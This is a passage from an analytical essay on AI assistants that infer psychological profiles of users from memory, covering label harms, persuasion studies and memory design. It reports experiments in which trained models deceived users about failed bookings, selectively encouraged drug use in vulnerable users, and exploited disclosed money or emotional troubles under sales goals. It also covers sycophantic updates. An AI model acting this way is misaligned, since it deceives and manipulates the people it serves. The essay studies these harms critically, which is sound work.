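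A 2.3 percent success rate means about 42 false alarms for every correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant does next. If it asks how the person is doing, 42 people get a question they didn't need and one person in danger gets a chance to talk. Many people would accept that. If it instead records that all 43 are suicidal, 42 people have a false label that could affect the advice they get about work, relationships or health long afterwards.

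Permanent labels also accumulate. With a specificity of 95 percent, about 5 percent of users get a false alarm in any one week. If the errors were random, 93 percent of users (1 − 0.95⁵²) would get at least one within a year. Real errors would probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as crime writers and people with a dark sense of humor, so fewer users would be falsely labeled, but each would accumulate more false labels.

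### How labels affect people

A diagnostic label can change how others see someone even when the problem is mild. *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health* (Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 261 and 684 participants. Adding a label made participants more likely to think a person with marginal problems needed professional treatment. Some evidence suggested it also increased empathy and support for special allowances at work, school and home. But labels may also have made participants think the person had less control over the problem and was less likely to recover.

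Those experiments measured what people thought of somebody else. Labeling theory, popular in the 1970s and 1980s, makes a stronger claim about the labeled person. As *Label matters* summarizes it, someone labeled mentally ill adopts that role and develops a fairly stable identity around it. The theory has been widely criticized, and many people are diagnosed, get treatment and recover.

A label can also be a relief. Ruth might be glad to learn that her nightly fear has a name, that other people have it and that therapists know how to treat it. A diagnosis is often how people get treatment, sick leave or adjustments at work. An assistant's private note offers none of these benefits unless the user sees it and takes the problem to a professional.

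An early label can bias clinicians' later judgments. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologist Maurice Temerlin had clinicians listen to an actor playing a mentally healthy man, after a respected figure had remarked that the man was psychotic. Sixty percent of the psychiatrists diagnosed psychosis, and nobody in the comparison groups did. In 1974, Ellen Langer and Robert Abelson showed therapists an interview with a man described as either a job applicant or a patient. Psychodynamic therapists judged him more disturbed when he was called a patient, while behavior therapists, whose training emphasizes observable behavior, rated him about the same either way.

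These experiments are old, and giving weight to a colleague's opinion is often reasonable. Doing so is riskier when nobody can tell how weak the evidence for that opinion was. This is usually the case when a model reads "prone to anxiety" in its own stored notes.

Users may not notice when an assistant infers something wrong about them, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate, a tendency psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a 1949 study, Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual results from a personality test. They rated the descriptions about 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy, although all of them had received the same text, much of it from an astrology book.

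An assistant can produce a similar effect from very little information. The programmer Simon Willison describes an example in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024). ChatGPT's early memory held only a few notes about him, mostly on software projects, when he asked it to tell him something he might not know about himself. It praised his "imaginative problem-solving", which stopped seeming insightful as soon as he compared it with the notes. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a doctor, describes being troubled by how readily he had accepted ChatGPT's summary of the themes of his year as a considered verdict. That summary drew on 909 conversations, far more information than Willison's notes, and may well have been right.

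Participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated the profiles from the chat and the questionnaire as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although the two agreed only moderately. The researchers did not include a fake profile, so they could not measure how much the Barnum effect raised the ratings. The result still suggests that letting users review the assistant's notes about them works better for facts than for psychology. Ruth would notice at once if the assistant had stored the wrong age, but she might agree with almost any plausible explanation of her worry.

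### Whether a label can confirm itself

These effects could combine into a loop. Suppose Ruth has one bad night and the assistant records that she has an anxious personality. When she later asks how to tell her manager that a project is late, it suggests anxiety is making the conversation seem harder than it is. She starts to describe her problems at work as anxiety too. The assistant then finds anxiety in more of her messages, and the note looks better supported.

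Some evidence suggests that an assistant can save a user's passing state as a lasting label. Zaman and Hoque give examples from real ChatGPT memories but did not measure how often this happens. In tests with simulated users, Mao and colleagues found that agents often saved claims with more authority than the user had given them.

The most thorough tests have examined how a label changes a model's replies. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 responses from six models to people deciding between two options, such as joining coworkers for drinks or going home to rest. When users said they were autistic, the models were on average 2.4 times as likely to advise declining a social invitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74 percent of the time when users said they were autistic and 16 percent when they did not mention autism.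 Most models also steered autistic users away from dating and new experiences.

Some of this advice may suit the person. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults, and some found the responses affirming, while others found them infantilizing. One objected that such advice "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". The models are now fairly old, and the label was in the user's message rather than a stored note, though stored notes also reach a model through the prompt. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found that adding "I have a mental health condition" to a short biography modestly lowered several models' scores on ordinary tasks.

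It is much less certain whether users adopt an assistant's label. The Barnum effect makes it plausible that they would accept one at first, but that doesn't mean they would go on to live by it. None of these studies followed people for months to see whether an assistant's label changed how they saw themselves or what they did.

The last part of the loop, in which new conversations seem to confirm the label, is still conjecture, but a calculation shows how it could happen. Suppose a system starts with 10 percent confidence that Ruth has an anxious personality, and treats each mention of anxiety as twice as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. After five mentions, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, or 78 percent. But if Ruth mentions anxiety only because the assistant keeps asking about it, she would have done so whether or not the label was right, and the system's confidence should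 still be 10 percent. An assistant doesn't normally keep explicit odds, but software that summarizes past chats could make the same mistake by treating her answers to the assistant's questions as independent evidence.

The loop could also break at several points. Ruth might reject the label, or her friends might tell her it doesn't fit. She might take the label seriously, get treatment and improve, in which case even a crude label would have helped. But if the assistant kept the old note after she recovered, it could still interpret her ordinary worries as symptoms.

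Researchers could use a harmless trait to test whether an assistant's mistaken belief about a user changes the user and the assistant's later notes. They would recruit volunteers who had agreed to some deception, add a note to half of the assistants' memories that the user prefers planning to improvising, and leave it there for two months. They would then compare how the two groups described themselves, what they chose to do and what new notes their assistants had written. The most important comparison would be among volunteers who had preferred improvising at the start, because the note would be false for them.

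## Experiments on manipulation and persuasion using knowledge of the user

Even an assistant that judges a user accurately could harm them, because it would know how to influence them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individual users, but warns that a model which understands someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the appeals most likely to overcome their resistance, and could gradually change what they want.

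### The incentive argument

Manipulation can happen without anyone intending harm. Some people approve of replies that are bad for them. If developers train an assistant partly on users' approval, or on how long they keep chatting, training will favor an assistant that recognizes those people and gives them what they like. A psychological user model makes them easier to recognize.

Let p(t) be the share of users of type t, and r(t, a) the rating that such a user gives to reply a. An assistant that can't tell the types apart has to treat everyone alike, so the best average rating it can get is

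max over a of Σ p(t) r(t, a).

An assistant that can tell them apart chooses the best-rated reply for each type and gets

Σ p(t) [max over a of r(t, a)],

which is never lower. Suppose 2 percent of users give full marks for encouraging a bad habit and none for honest advice, while the other 98 percent do the reverse. Honest advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, and encouraging only the 2 percent earns 1.

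The same inequality holds if r measures what is good for users instead of what they like, and then accurate knowledge can only help them. The effect of a psychological model therefore depends on what developers train the assistant to pursue.

Developers train models on user approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that the effect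 was widespread.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably a better target, but Ruth could be satisfied for years with an assistant that calms her down every night.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the argument with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers converted especially good and bad ratings into thumbs up and thumbs down. They retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

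In the therapy setting, a user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated replies higher when they supported giving in. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft, and advising users on how to go about them. In another setting, where the trip-booking software failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.

Real people seeking therapy would not all reward such replies, so the researchers next divided the users into two groups. The "gameable" users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users seemed independent and did not reward it. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. Two users could send almost identical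 messages and get opposite replies because their backgrounds described them differently. The result also held when the descriptions did not call the gameable users gullible, so the model could learn from other cues.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would have missed this harmful behavior, because the model trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse on them than the original model. Mixing in safety data did little to stop the behavior, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

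The researchers also had some of the trained models write out their reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the models nearly always justified their harmful replies as good for the user. An assistant's belief, or at least its claim, that it is acting in someone's interest is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users. Each conversation lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over longer ones was too unstable to be informative. A real user who took the chatbot's advice might regret it and stop giving good ratings. Companies also combine user approval with other rewards, such as accuracy and safety, which might outweigh it. The researchers used Llama-3-8B, which is now an old model, but they got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The study shows that training can produce targeting, but not that any company's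 training has done so.

### When the system cannot tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* that withholding the knowledge a model needs to target particular users can spread the harm instead of preventing it. They trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied from zero to half the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues also used, where people ask whether they behaved badly.

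When the model could not see what each user wanted, it became more likely to side with everyone. The rate at which it sided with posters who had been in the wrong rose by about three to four percentage points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training. Without validation-seekers in training, the rate stayed at roughly its original 34 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the model had lost its judgment or lowered its standards. Let H be the share of blameless posters the model sides with, F the share of posters at fault it sides with, and z the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Then

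d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Here d′ measures how well the model separates blameless posters from those at fault, and a lower c means it sides with posters more readily. The original model sided with 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of those at fault, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. When validation-seekers made up half of the training users, c fell by about 0.46 and d′ rose slightly. Those changes correspond to siding with roughly 79 percent of blameless posters and 50 percent of those at fault. The model could still distinguish the two groups, but it less often told posters who were at fault that they were.

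Asking the model to be honest made almost no difference. The rate at which it sided with posters who were at fault rose by 11 points when they asked for honesty and by 13 points when they didn't.

The researchers then gave the model each user's goal during training, and it began to target users who wanted validation. It sided with them at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault. When other posters were at fault, it sided with them less often than the original model had. In one version, the goal appeared in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. A stored note that Ruth likes reassurance could give a model similar information. Under this kind of training, the note would concentrate the harm on people like her and spare others, while removing it would expose everyone to some of the harm.

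These results come from simulated users and one small family of models, with a partial check on a second, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial assistants. But they suggest that a company cannot fix a bad training goal just by forbidding psychological notes.

Changing what training rewards can reduce misbehavior in persuasive models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences, and a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, despite instructions to be truthful. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found much more misaligned behavior when training rewarded only how far a listener's beliefs shifted. Also rewarding acceptable methods, giving clearer guidance on strategy, and starting with a better model could make models better behaved and more persuasive.

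### Goals set by a business

An assistant can also get a harmful goal from an instruction. Companies that put chatbots on their websites write the system prompt, which customers never see. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on everyday choices between two options. It first recorded which option each model recommended by itself, then told the model to promote the other one.

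In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials when it had no sales goal. When given a sales goal, it recommended the voucher and began its advice with "Considering how tight things are right now".

Jiang and colleagues paired each disclosure with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more often a model used the customer's situation to persuade them when it had a sales goal, then subtracted the increase for the opposite statement. Across the nine open-source models, the difference was 6.7 points for emotional distress and 10.4 for financial strain. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. Of the 15 models, 12 used at least one of these two vulnerabilities to promote the company's preferred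 option.

The newer GPT models behaved quite differently. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's choice. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31 percent of replies, but the goal increased its use of the customer's situation less when customers were short of money than when they said money was no issue. Developers can evidently build models that resist this kind of instruction.

The customers in this study mentioned their problems in the message itself. An assistant with persistent memory could know about such problems from a conversation months earlier, and a business's instruction could lead the assistant to use them in a sales pitch. In practice, this would depend on whether the company shared memory with outside businesses.

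The study measured what models wrote, not whether anyone followed the advice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, in which the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether a model changed beliefs or behavior. According to Jiang and colleagues, when Sabour and colleagues gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective, the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful, so good ratings would not reveal the manipulation.

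### Persuasion with and without personal data

The incentive argument also assumes that knowing a person makes it easier to influence them. The best-known evidence is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people debate an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to argue more persuasively.

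Participants had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data. This odds ratio of 1.812 means that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time (1.812/2.812).

However, the 81.2 percent increase combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4 had an odds ratio of 1.219 against the same human baseline, so the data alone raised the odds by a factor of about 1.49 (1.812/1.219). This comparison has roughly 150 people in each group and a P value of .04. By a normal approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from an increase of about 2 percent to more than a doubling of the odds. The same data did not measurably help human debaters.

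Much larger experiments found that personalization made models slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reported experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers personalized the chats by putting participants' opinions and reasons in the prompt, by training models on personal data, or by using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

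On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5 percent. No single personalization method added more than one point. Telling models to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

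A later experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that AI persuades mainly through the amount of information it provides. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, but when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the interval around Salvi and colleagues' estimate is wide enough to include a modest effect. The tasks also differed, since their participants defended assigned positions while Hackenburg and colleagues' participants discussed their own opinions. Basic demographic facts may be less useful when people discuss their own opinions, because they reveal so much about their views during the conversation.

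Psychological information could be more useful for persuasion than demographics. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites work in which messages matched to people's personality or values outperformed generic ones, but also large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more money in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals personalized for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. An inaccurate psychological model might therefore make an assistant less persuasive, which would give users some protection from manipulation but also make the assistant less helpful.

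### Why no trial covers months of intimate memory

An assistant that has talked to Ruth on forty nights has information about her that a demographic survey would not include, such as when she is most frightened and which replies calm her. No published trial gives a model that kind of information about a real person.

| Study | What the system had to work with | Length of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts from a survey | One debate of about 10 minutes |
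| Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*) | Political opinions and reasons, with up to nine other facts | One chat, on average 9 minutes |
| *Talk2AI* | Conversations on one assigned topic | Four weekly sessions |
| *MERIT* | A record of which appeals had worked on each invented customer | More than ten simulated years |

*Talk2AI* (2026) is one of the few studies to follow people for several weeks. It randomly assigned 770 Italian adults to one of four models, but it did not compare a model that knew them well with one that didn't. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested a car insurance sales agent with a memory closer to the kind discussed here. The agent records each customer's trust, past concessions and responses to different appeals, along with why an appeal worked. Its replies scored higher for persuasive appeal than those of other memory systems, but the 60 customers were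 constructed personas, so the result does not show that the method would work on people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly personalized its messages, and most of the research used single exchanges. The lack of evidence has practical causes. Getting people to confide in an assistant for months costs more than recruiting strangers for ten minutes, and companies control the memory systems that already hold such conversations. Ethics boards would also object to using someone's real fears to push them toward a harmful choice. Akbulut and colleagues limited their own experiments to small stakes for a similar reason.

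The small effect in the political experiments therefore doesn't show that intimate knowledge of a user is harmless. It may be harder to change people's minds about immigration than to persuade them to keep talking to an assistant late at night, and a model that has someone's responses to forty of its replies could learn by trial and error what works on them. But most of the persuasive effect may come from clear arguments and plenty of facts, and then even a detailed psychological model would add little. Short trials can't distinguish these possibilities, though they can show whether an effect lasts. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

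### What a model infers without stored notes

An assistant can still infer things about a user within a conversation when persistent memory is switched off. Some of these inferences may exist only in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Researchers look for them with linear probes. A probe takes the list of activations h at one point in the network and calculates

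P(attribute) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on conversations in which they already know the answer, such as whether the user is a child. If the probe then works on new conversations, the activations contain information about the attribute.

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B for users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, using several thousand synthetic conversations for each. The probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate when the researchers added a prompt about the user. The dashboard displays the model's apparent assumptions about a user and lets the user change them, including, in principle, assumptions that no stored note records.

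*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises a serious objection to those accuracies by showing that a simple program that only counted words and short letter sequences did about as well. Both reached 98 percent for age, and for gender the probe reached 94 percent and the program 92 percent. The role-played users' wording gave away their attributes, so the probe may have detected only the wording, though the model may still have had a representation of the user. The same doubt applies to the probes in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studied how models infer demographics from stereotyped cues and checked their representations over several rounds of conversation.

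*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced which neurons contributed to a model's conclusion about a user. In one task, the user mentioned liking the gym and heavy weights, and the model had to fill in the user's gender in a form like a Wikipedia summary box. The researchers forced the model to state a conclusion, so the test does not show how often it forms one in an ordinary chat.

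All of this research concerns demographics, so it doesn't establish that models internally represent something like "reassurance keeps her worry going". The better evidence for psychological attributes is behavioral. Models can estimate personality and depression from a conversation with limited accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues' models used a fear or money problem after reading one sentence about it.

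Turning memory off still prevents an inference made in one conversation from shaping advice in later ones, unless the user brings the subject up again. It also leaves no profile for a partner or a court to read. But an internal inference is harder for the user to check than a written note. If a company promised not to build psychological models but meant only that it stored no notes about users' psychology, users would still be exposed to manipulation within a single long conversation.

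### Honest disagreement

The same knowledge could help an assistant tell people things they don't want to hear. Suppose Ruth once waited half an hour before asking about her heart and found that the fear faded. An assistant that remembers this can remind her, and she may find her own experience more convincing than a general statement about anxiety. If it also knows about her father's heart attack, it can acknowledge why the flutter frightens her before declining to judge again whether it is dangerous. But an assistant with something to sell could use her father's heart attack to get her to buy a heart monitor.

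Akbulut and colleagues distinguish these uses by how the influence works. In rational persuasion, the purpose is open and the person can examine the evidence offered. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason. The reminder about the half hour would count as rational persuasion if the assistant told Ruth the reason for it and she could judge whether the two nights were alike. The sales pitch would probably stop working if she knew how the assistant had chosen it.

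There is some evidence that a model can use its knowledge of a user's vulnerability to protect them. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.4-mini had instructions to sell seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to pay for it. Other models treated the same kind of disclosure as an opportunity to sell.

But knowing what a person wants does not guarantee better judgment. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model that could see users' goals challenged people more when they had not asked for validation, yet its replies were no better at reflecting who was at fault than the original model's. A note that Ruth wants honesty might make an assistant disagree with her more without making its objections more accurate.

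If personal knowledge adds only about 5 percent to an assistant's influence, as the persuasion trials suggest, it will do little to help people accept a hard truth or to mislead them. If months of conversation add much more, both effects could be large, and the assistant's goal would matter more.

No one appears to have published a test of whether people accept justified disagreement more readily from an assistant that knows them. Such a test would need to have the assistant argue the wrong side on some questions. Otherwise, an assistant that had only become more persuasive would look more honest.

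## Design options and legal limits

Developers decide what an assistant can carry from one conversation to the next, which limits how much it can help or harm someone like Ruth. They could give it no memory across conversations, let it store only facts and stated preferences, or restrict it to short-lived notes about danger. They could also have it build something like a case formulation, with either the user able to read and correct it or a clinician supervising it.

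| Design | Harmful agreement | Manipulation | Mislabeling | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory across conversations | Misses repeated questions and can still flatter within a chat | Can use only what the user reveals in that chat | No label outlasts the chat | No profile, but the company may still hold the chats |
| Facts and stated preferences | Preferences can make it worse; a dated log might help | Facts about debts or fears are still useful to a seller | Low for facts that someone can check against the chat | Often includes health information |
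| Short-lived danger notes | Help only in rare emergencies | Low if they stay out of ordinary replies | A false alarm expires | Very sensitive, but brief |
| Formulation the user can read and correct | Could give the assistant a reason to disagree, which the user can delete | High, because it describes what moves the person | High, because users may accept a wrong theory | Easy to read for anyone with the password |
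| Formulation under a clinician's supervision | A clinician might notice replies that feed the problem | Lower if the clinician controls its use | Lower, though clinicians disagree about causes | Stronger legal protection, but more readers |

### What each design would do for Ruth

An assistant without memory would be the safest of the five on the November night when Ruth's flutter has become dangerous, because it would tell her the same warning signs it tells everyone else. On the other nights, it would keep reinforcing her worry. Removing memory doesn't prevent flattery either, since the models that Jain and colleagues tested often sided with people who were in the wrong, even without any information about them.

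The second design mixes two kinds of note that may have opposite effects. Noting that Ruth prefers quick reassurance makes the problem worse. A dated log of her questions and her doctor's findings might help, especially with a general rule against repeating a verdict she has already heard. The log would need to include the assistant's replies, since notes that leave out its corrections can increase sycophancy.

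Ruth could also write down a preference that counters flattery while she is calm, such as "If I ask about the same flutter again, ask what's different tonight and don't tell me I'm fine." The assistant would then get much of the practical benefit of a formulation without inferring anything about her. Psychiatric advance directives similarly let people set out, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a crisis.

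The difficulty arises when Ruth tells the assistant at eleven that night to ignore the instruction. Developers could delay such changes until the next morning, but let any new symptom override the instruction immediately. Some people would resent software that holds them to their earlier wishes, so Ruth would have to agree to the delay as well.

Danger notes would help the man who asked about a home for his dog, and OpenAI's own tests suggest they make replies safer in such cases. They would not affect the ordinary flattery that most users encounter.

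Letting Ruth edit the formulation creates a different weakness, because she can remove the part that makes the assistant disagree with her, and people tend to like agreement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes a Stanford study in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also trusted such systems more and wanted to use them again. If Ruth deletes the line about reassurance, the assistant should comply, because otherwise it would keep a theory about her that she has rejected and can't remove. But without that line, the assistant would be back to the second design.

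A clinician could do things that an editing page can't, such as sending Ruth for another heart recording. The main obstacle is the number of clinicians needed. If reviewing one person's formulation took ten minutes a month, a million users would need about 167,000 hours of review a month, or roughly 1,400 clinicians each reviewing for 120 hours a month. Reviewers working at that pace might also approve whatever the model had drafted. The experiments by Temerlin and by Langer and Abelson showed that an earlier label can sway clinicians even when they hear or watch a recorded interview, and these reviewers would see only text.

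### The framework of Jewell and colleagues

Jewell and colleagues have proposed a fairly detailed plan for modeling a user's psychological state. The plan is for mental health apps, not general assistants, and it divides memory into four types.

Episodic memory holds dated events, such as the night Ruth looked up symptoms until 2 a.m. Each event is a separate record, so she could correct or delete one without altering the transcript. Semantic memory holds stable background, such as her job or her father's heart attack, and the system should check periodically that it is still true. Pattern memory holds what recurs across sessions and is the closest of the four to a case formulation. State-responsive memory represents the person's current state.

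A pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one source of evidence supports it. The framework gives more weight to structured questions and the user's own confirmation than to inferences from conversation. When a later session contradicts an established pattern, the system should weaken the pattern or begin retiring it, not explain the exception away.

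Jewell and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to future research, but the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a model wrongly sees a certain pattern in 20 percent of a person's sessions, and three sightings are enough to establish it. The chance of establishing a false pattern within n sessions is

1 − [0.8ⁿ + n(0.2)(0.8)ⁿ⁻¹ + (n(n − 1)/2)(0.2)²(0.8)ⁿ⁻²],

which is 32 percent after ten sessions and 99 percent after forty. A fixed count would therefore mislabel nearly everyone who used the assistant often enough. If the system instead required the pattern in more than half of the sessions, the chance after ten would be about 0.6 percent. This assumes that the errors are independent. A model that misreads Ruth's way of writing may repeat the mistake every night, and only a different source of evidence could expose it.

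The user's confirmation is a weaker second source than the framework implies, because people readily accept plausible descriptions of themselves. Testing one of the pattern's predictions would be more informative.

The framework treats the user's present state differently because it is expected to be temporary. The system updates it throughout a session and by default discards it at the end, so that one frightened evening isn't recorded as a lasting trait. During the session, signs of acute danger take priority over the other three types of memory. How far the system sets those aside should depend on how specific and severe the signs are.

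Discarding the state is a problem when someone is suicidal. If the man with the dog opened a new chat on Wednesday, the system would by default have lost what he revealed on Monday. Jewell and colleagues would let a system keep such information, but only for an explicit reason and under separate rules, not as an extension of episodic memory. OpenAI's safety summaries are one version of that exception.

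The framework is a proposal without outcome data, and nobody has tested whether organizing memory this way helps users more than a simpler method. Three of the authors work for Fit Minded, a company that Yuna Health paid for scientific services, and the rest work for Yuna. The article discloses these ties and states that its description of Yuna's product should not be taken as independent validation. It also proposes measures that an outside group could use, such as how often the system identifies false patterns and how often it retires a pattern after contrary evidence.

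### One note, written badly and well

A badly written note about Ruth might read: "Anxious personality. Imagines heart problems because of her father. Don't indulge her." It has no date or evidence, presents a problem as a trait, and treats as settled a medical question that the assistant cannot answer. A future model reading it could not tell that it began as a guess.

A better note would keep what happened apart from what it might mean.

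| Part of the note | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Observation | Ruth asked whether the same chest flutter was dangerous on 40 evenings between 20 August and 14 October 2026 |
| Evidence | Links to those messages, and to her report that a doctor examined the flutter in spring and called it harmless |
| Hypothesis | Reassurance may bring brief relief and keep the worry going |
| Confidence | Low; on 2 October she waited half an hour and the fear faded, but this has happened only once |
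| Alternative explanations | The flutter may be getting more frequent; poor sleep may worsen both the flutter and the worry; the spring recording may have missed a rhythm problem |
| What would count against it | She puts off asking for three weeks and has just as many bad nights |
| Expiry | 14 December 2026, unless Ruth renews it |
| Permitted uses | Replies about this flutter, after checking her message for new symptoms |
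| Prohibited uses | Judging whether a symptom is dangerous; unrelated topics; advertising; other apps |

The last three rows should be rules in the software, not just text in the prompt. A model may fail to follow an instruction to leave a note out of a reply about recipes, but it can't use a note that the software never retrieves. The software can also enforce the expiry date and delete the hypothesis if Ruth deletes the messages it was based on.

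The better note also reveals much more to a snooping partner or a lawyer than "anxious personality" does, though it is harder to misuse as a professional finding. Developers could reduce this exposure by storing links to messages instead of quotations and by requiring a second password.

### Consent before the inference exists

When Ruth turns on memory in January, neither she nor the company knows that by October the assistant will have inferred a reason for her worrying. She therefore probably can't give informed consent to that inference when she turns memory on.

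Users can still give meaningful consent in advance to a kind of inference and its uses, provided the company describes both. A patient who agrees to a blood test for diabetes can't know what it will show, but she knows what the doctor is looking for, why it matters and who will see the result. Ruth learns none of this from a request for permission to "remember useful context". She would learn much more of it from a request to look for habits that might be keeping a worry going, and to raise them with her.

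The assistant could ask again before storing a particular conclusion. Ruth could then reject the theory once she knew what it was, but her refusal would prevent only its storage, because the model would already have made the inference. Claude's notices about sensitive memories partly do this. Jewell and colleagues also propose that users consent to each type of memory separately.

The timing of a request for consent affects how freely the user can choose. Ruth might agree to anything at midnight if she thinks it will get her an answer about her heart, so the assistant should ask on a calmer day. Someone in a manic episode may be unable to weigh the question. If the assistant asks every few days, most users will probably start tapping "yes" without reading.

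Ruth also can't consent on behalf of other people, such as her father. Storing less protects him best, and a note that Ruth has "a family reason to worry about her heart" would be nearly as useful as a more detailed one.

### Whether showing the hypothesis can do harm

If Ruth can read the formulation, she can correct it, but reading it could also hurt her. Some patients in Chadwick's small study of therapy for psychosis found it upsetting to see their difficulties set out. A therapist can wait until a patient is ready, offer the formulation tentatively and stop if it goes badly, but a settings page shows everyone the same wording, even someone reading it alone at night.

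The most serious risk for Ruth is medical. If she learns that the assistant regards her questions as reassurance-seeking, she might decide that her symptoms are all in her head and say nothing when the flutter changes. A suicidal person could read a note that he "believes he is a burden" as confirmation that he is one. Jewell and colleagues name a related danger, that a system could repeatedly bring up a harmful story someone tells about themselves and so strengthen it.

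Hiding the hypothesis would avoid some of this harm but create other harms. Ruth couldn't correct the hypothesis if it were wrong, and the assistant would become less reassuring without explaining why. If she later found the note, she would have good reason to distrust everything the assistant had told her.

When an assistant tells a user about a pattern in her behavior, the wording and order probably matter. If she has asked about symptoms on forty evenings, the assistant could start with that fact, which they can both check, and ask what she makes of it before offering its own explanation. It could say "Asking seems to help for about an hour", which she can test, rather than label her "a reassurance-seeker". Any explanation should come with a reminder that new symptoms still need a doctor. Researchers could compare users who see the assistant's explanation with users who see only the log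 of their questions, and would need to measure delays in getting medical care as well as distress.

### European rules on health data and inferences

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, treats information about physical or mental health as a special category. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that Article 9 generally prohibits processing this data, with narrow exceptions. For a consumer assistant, the most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent.

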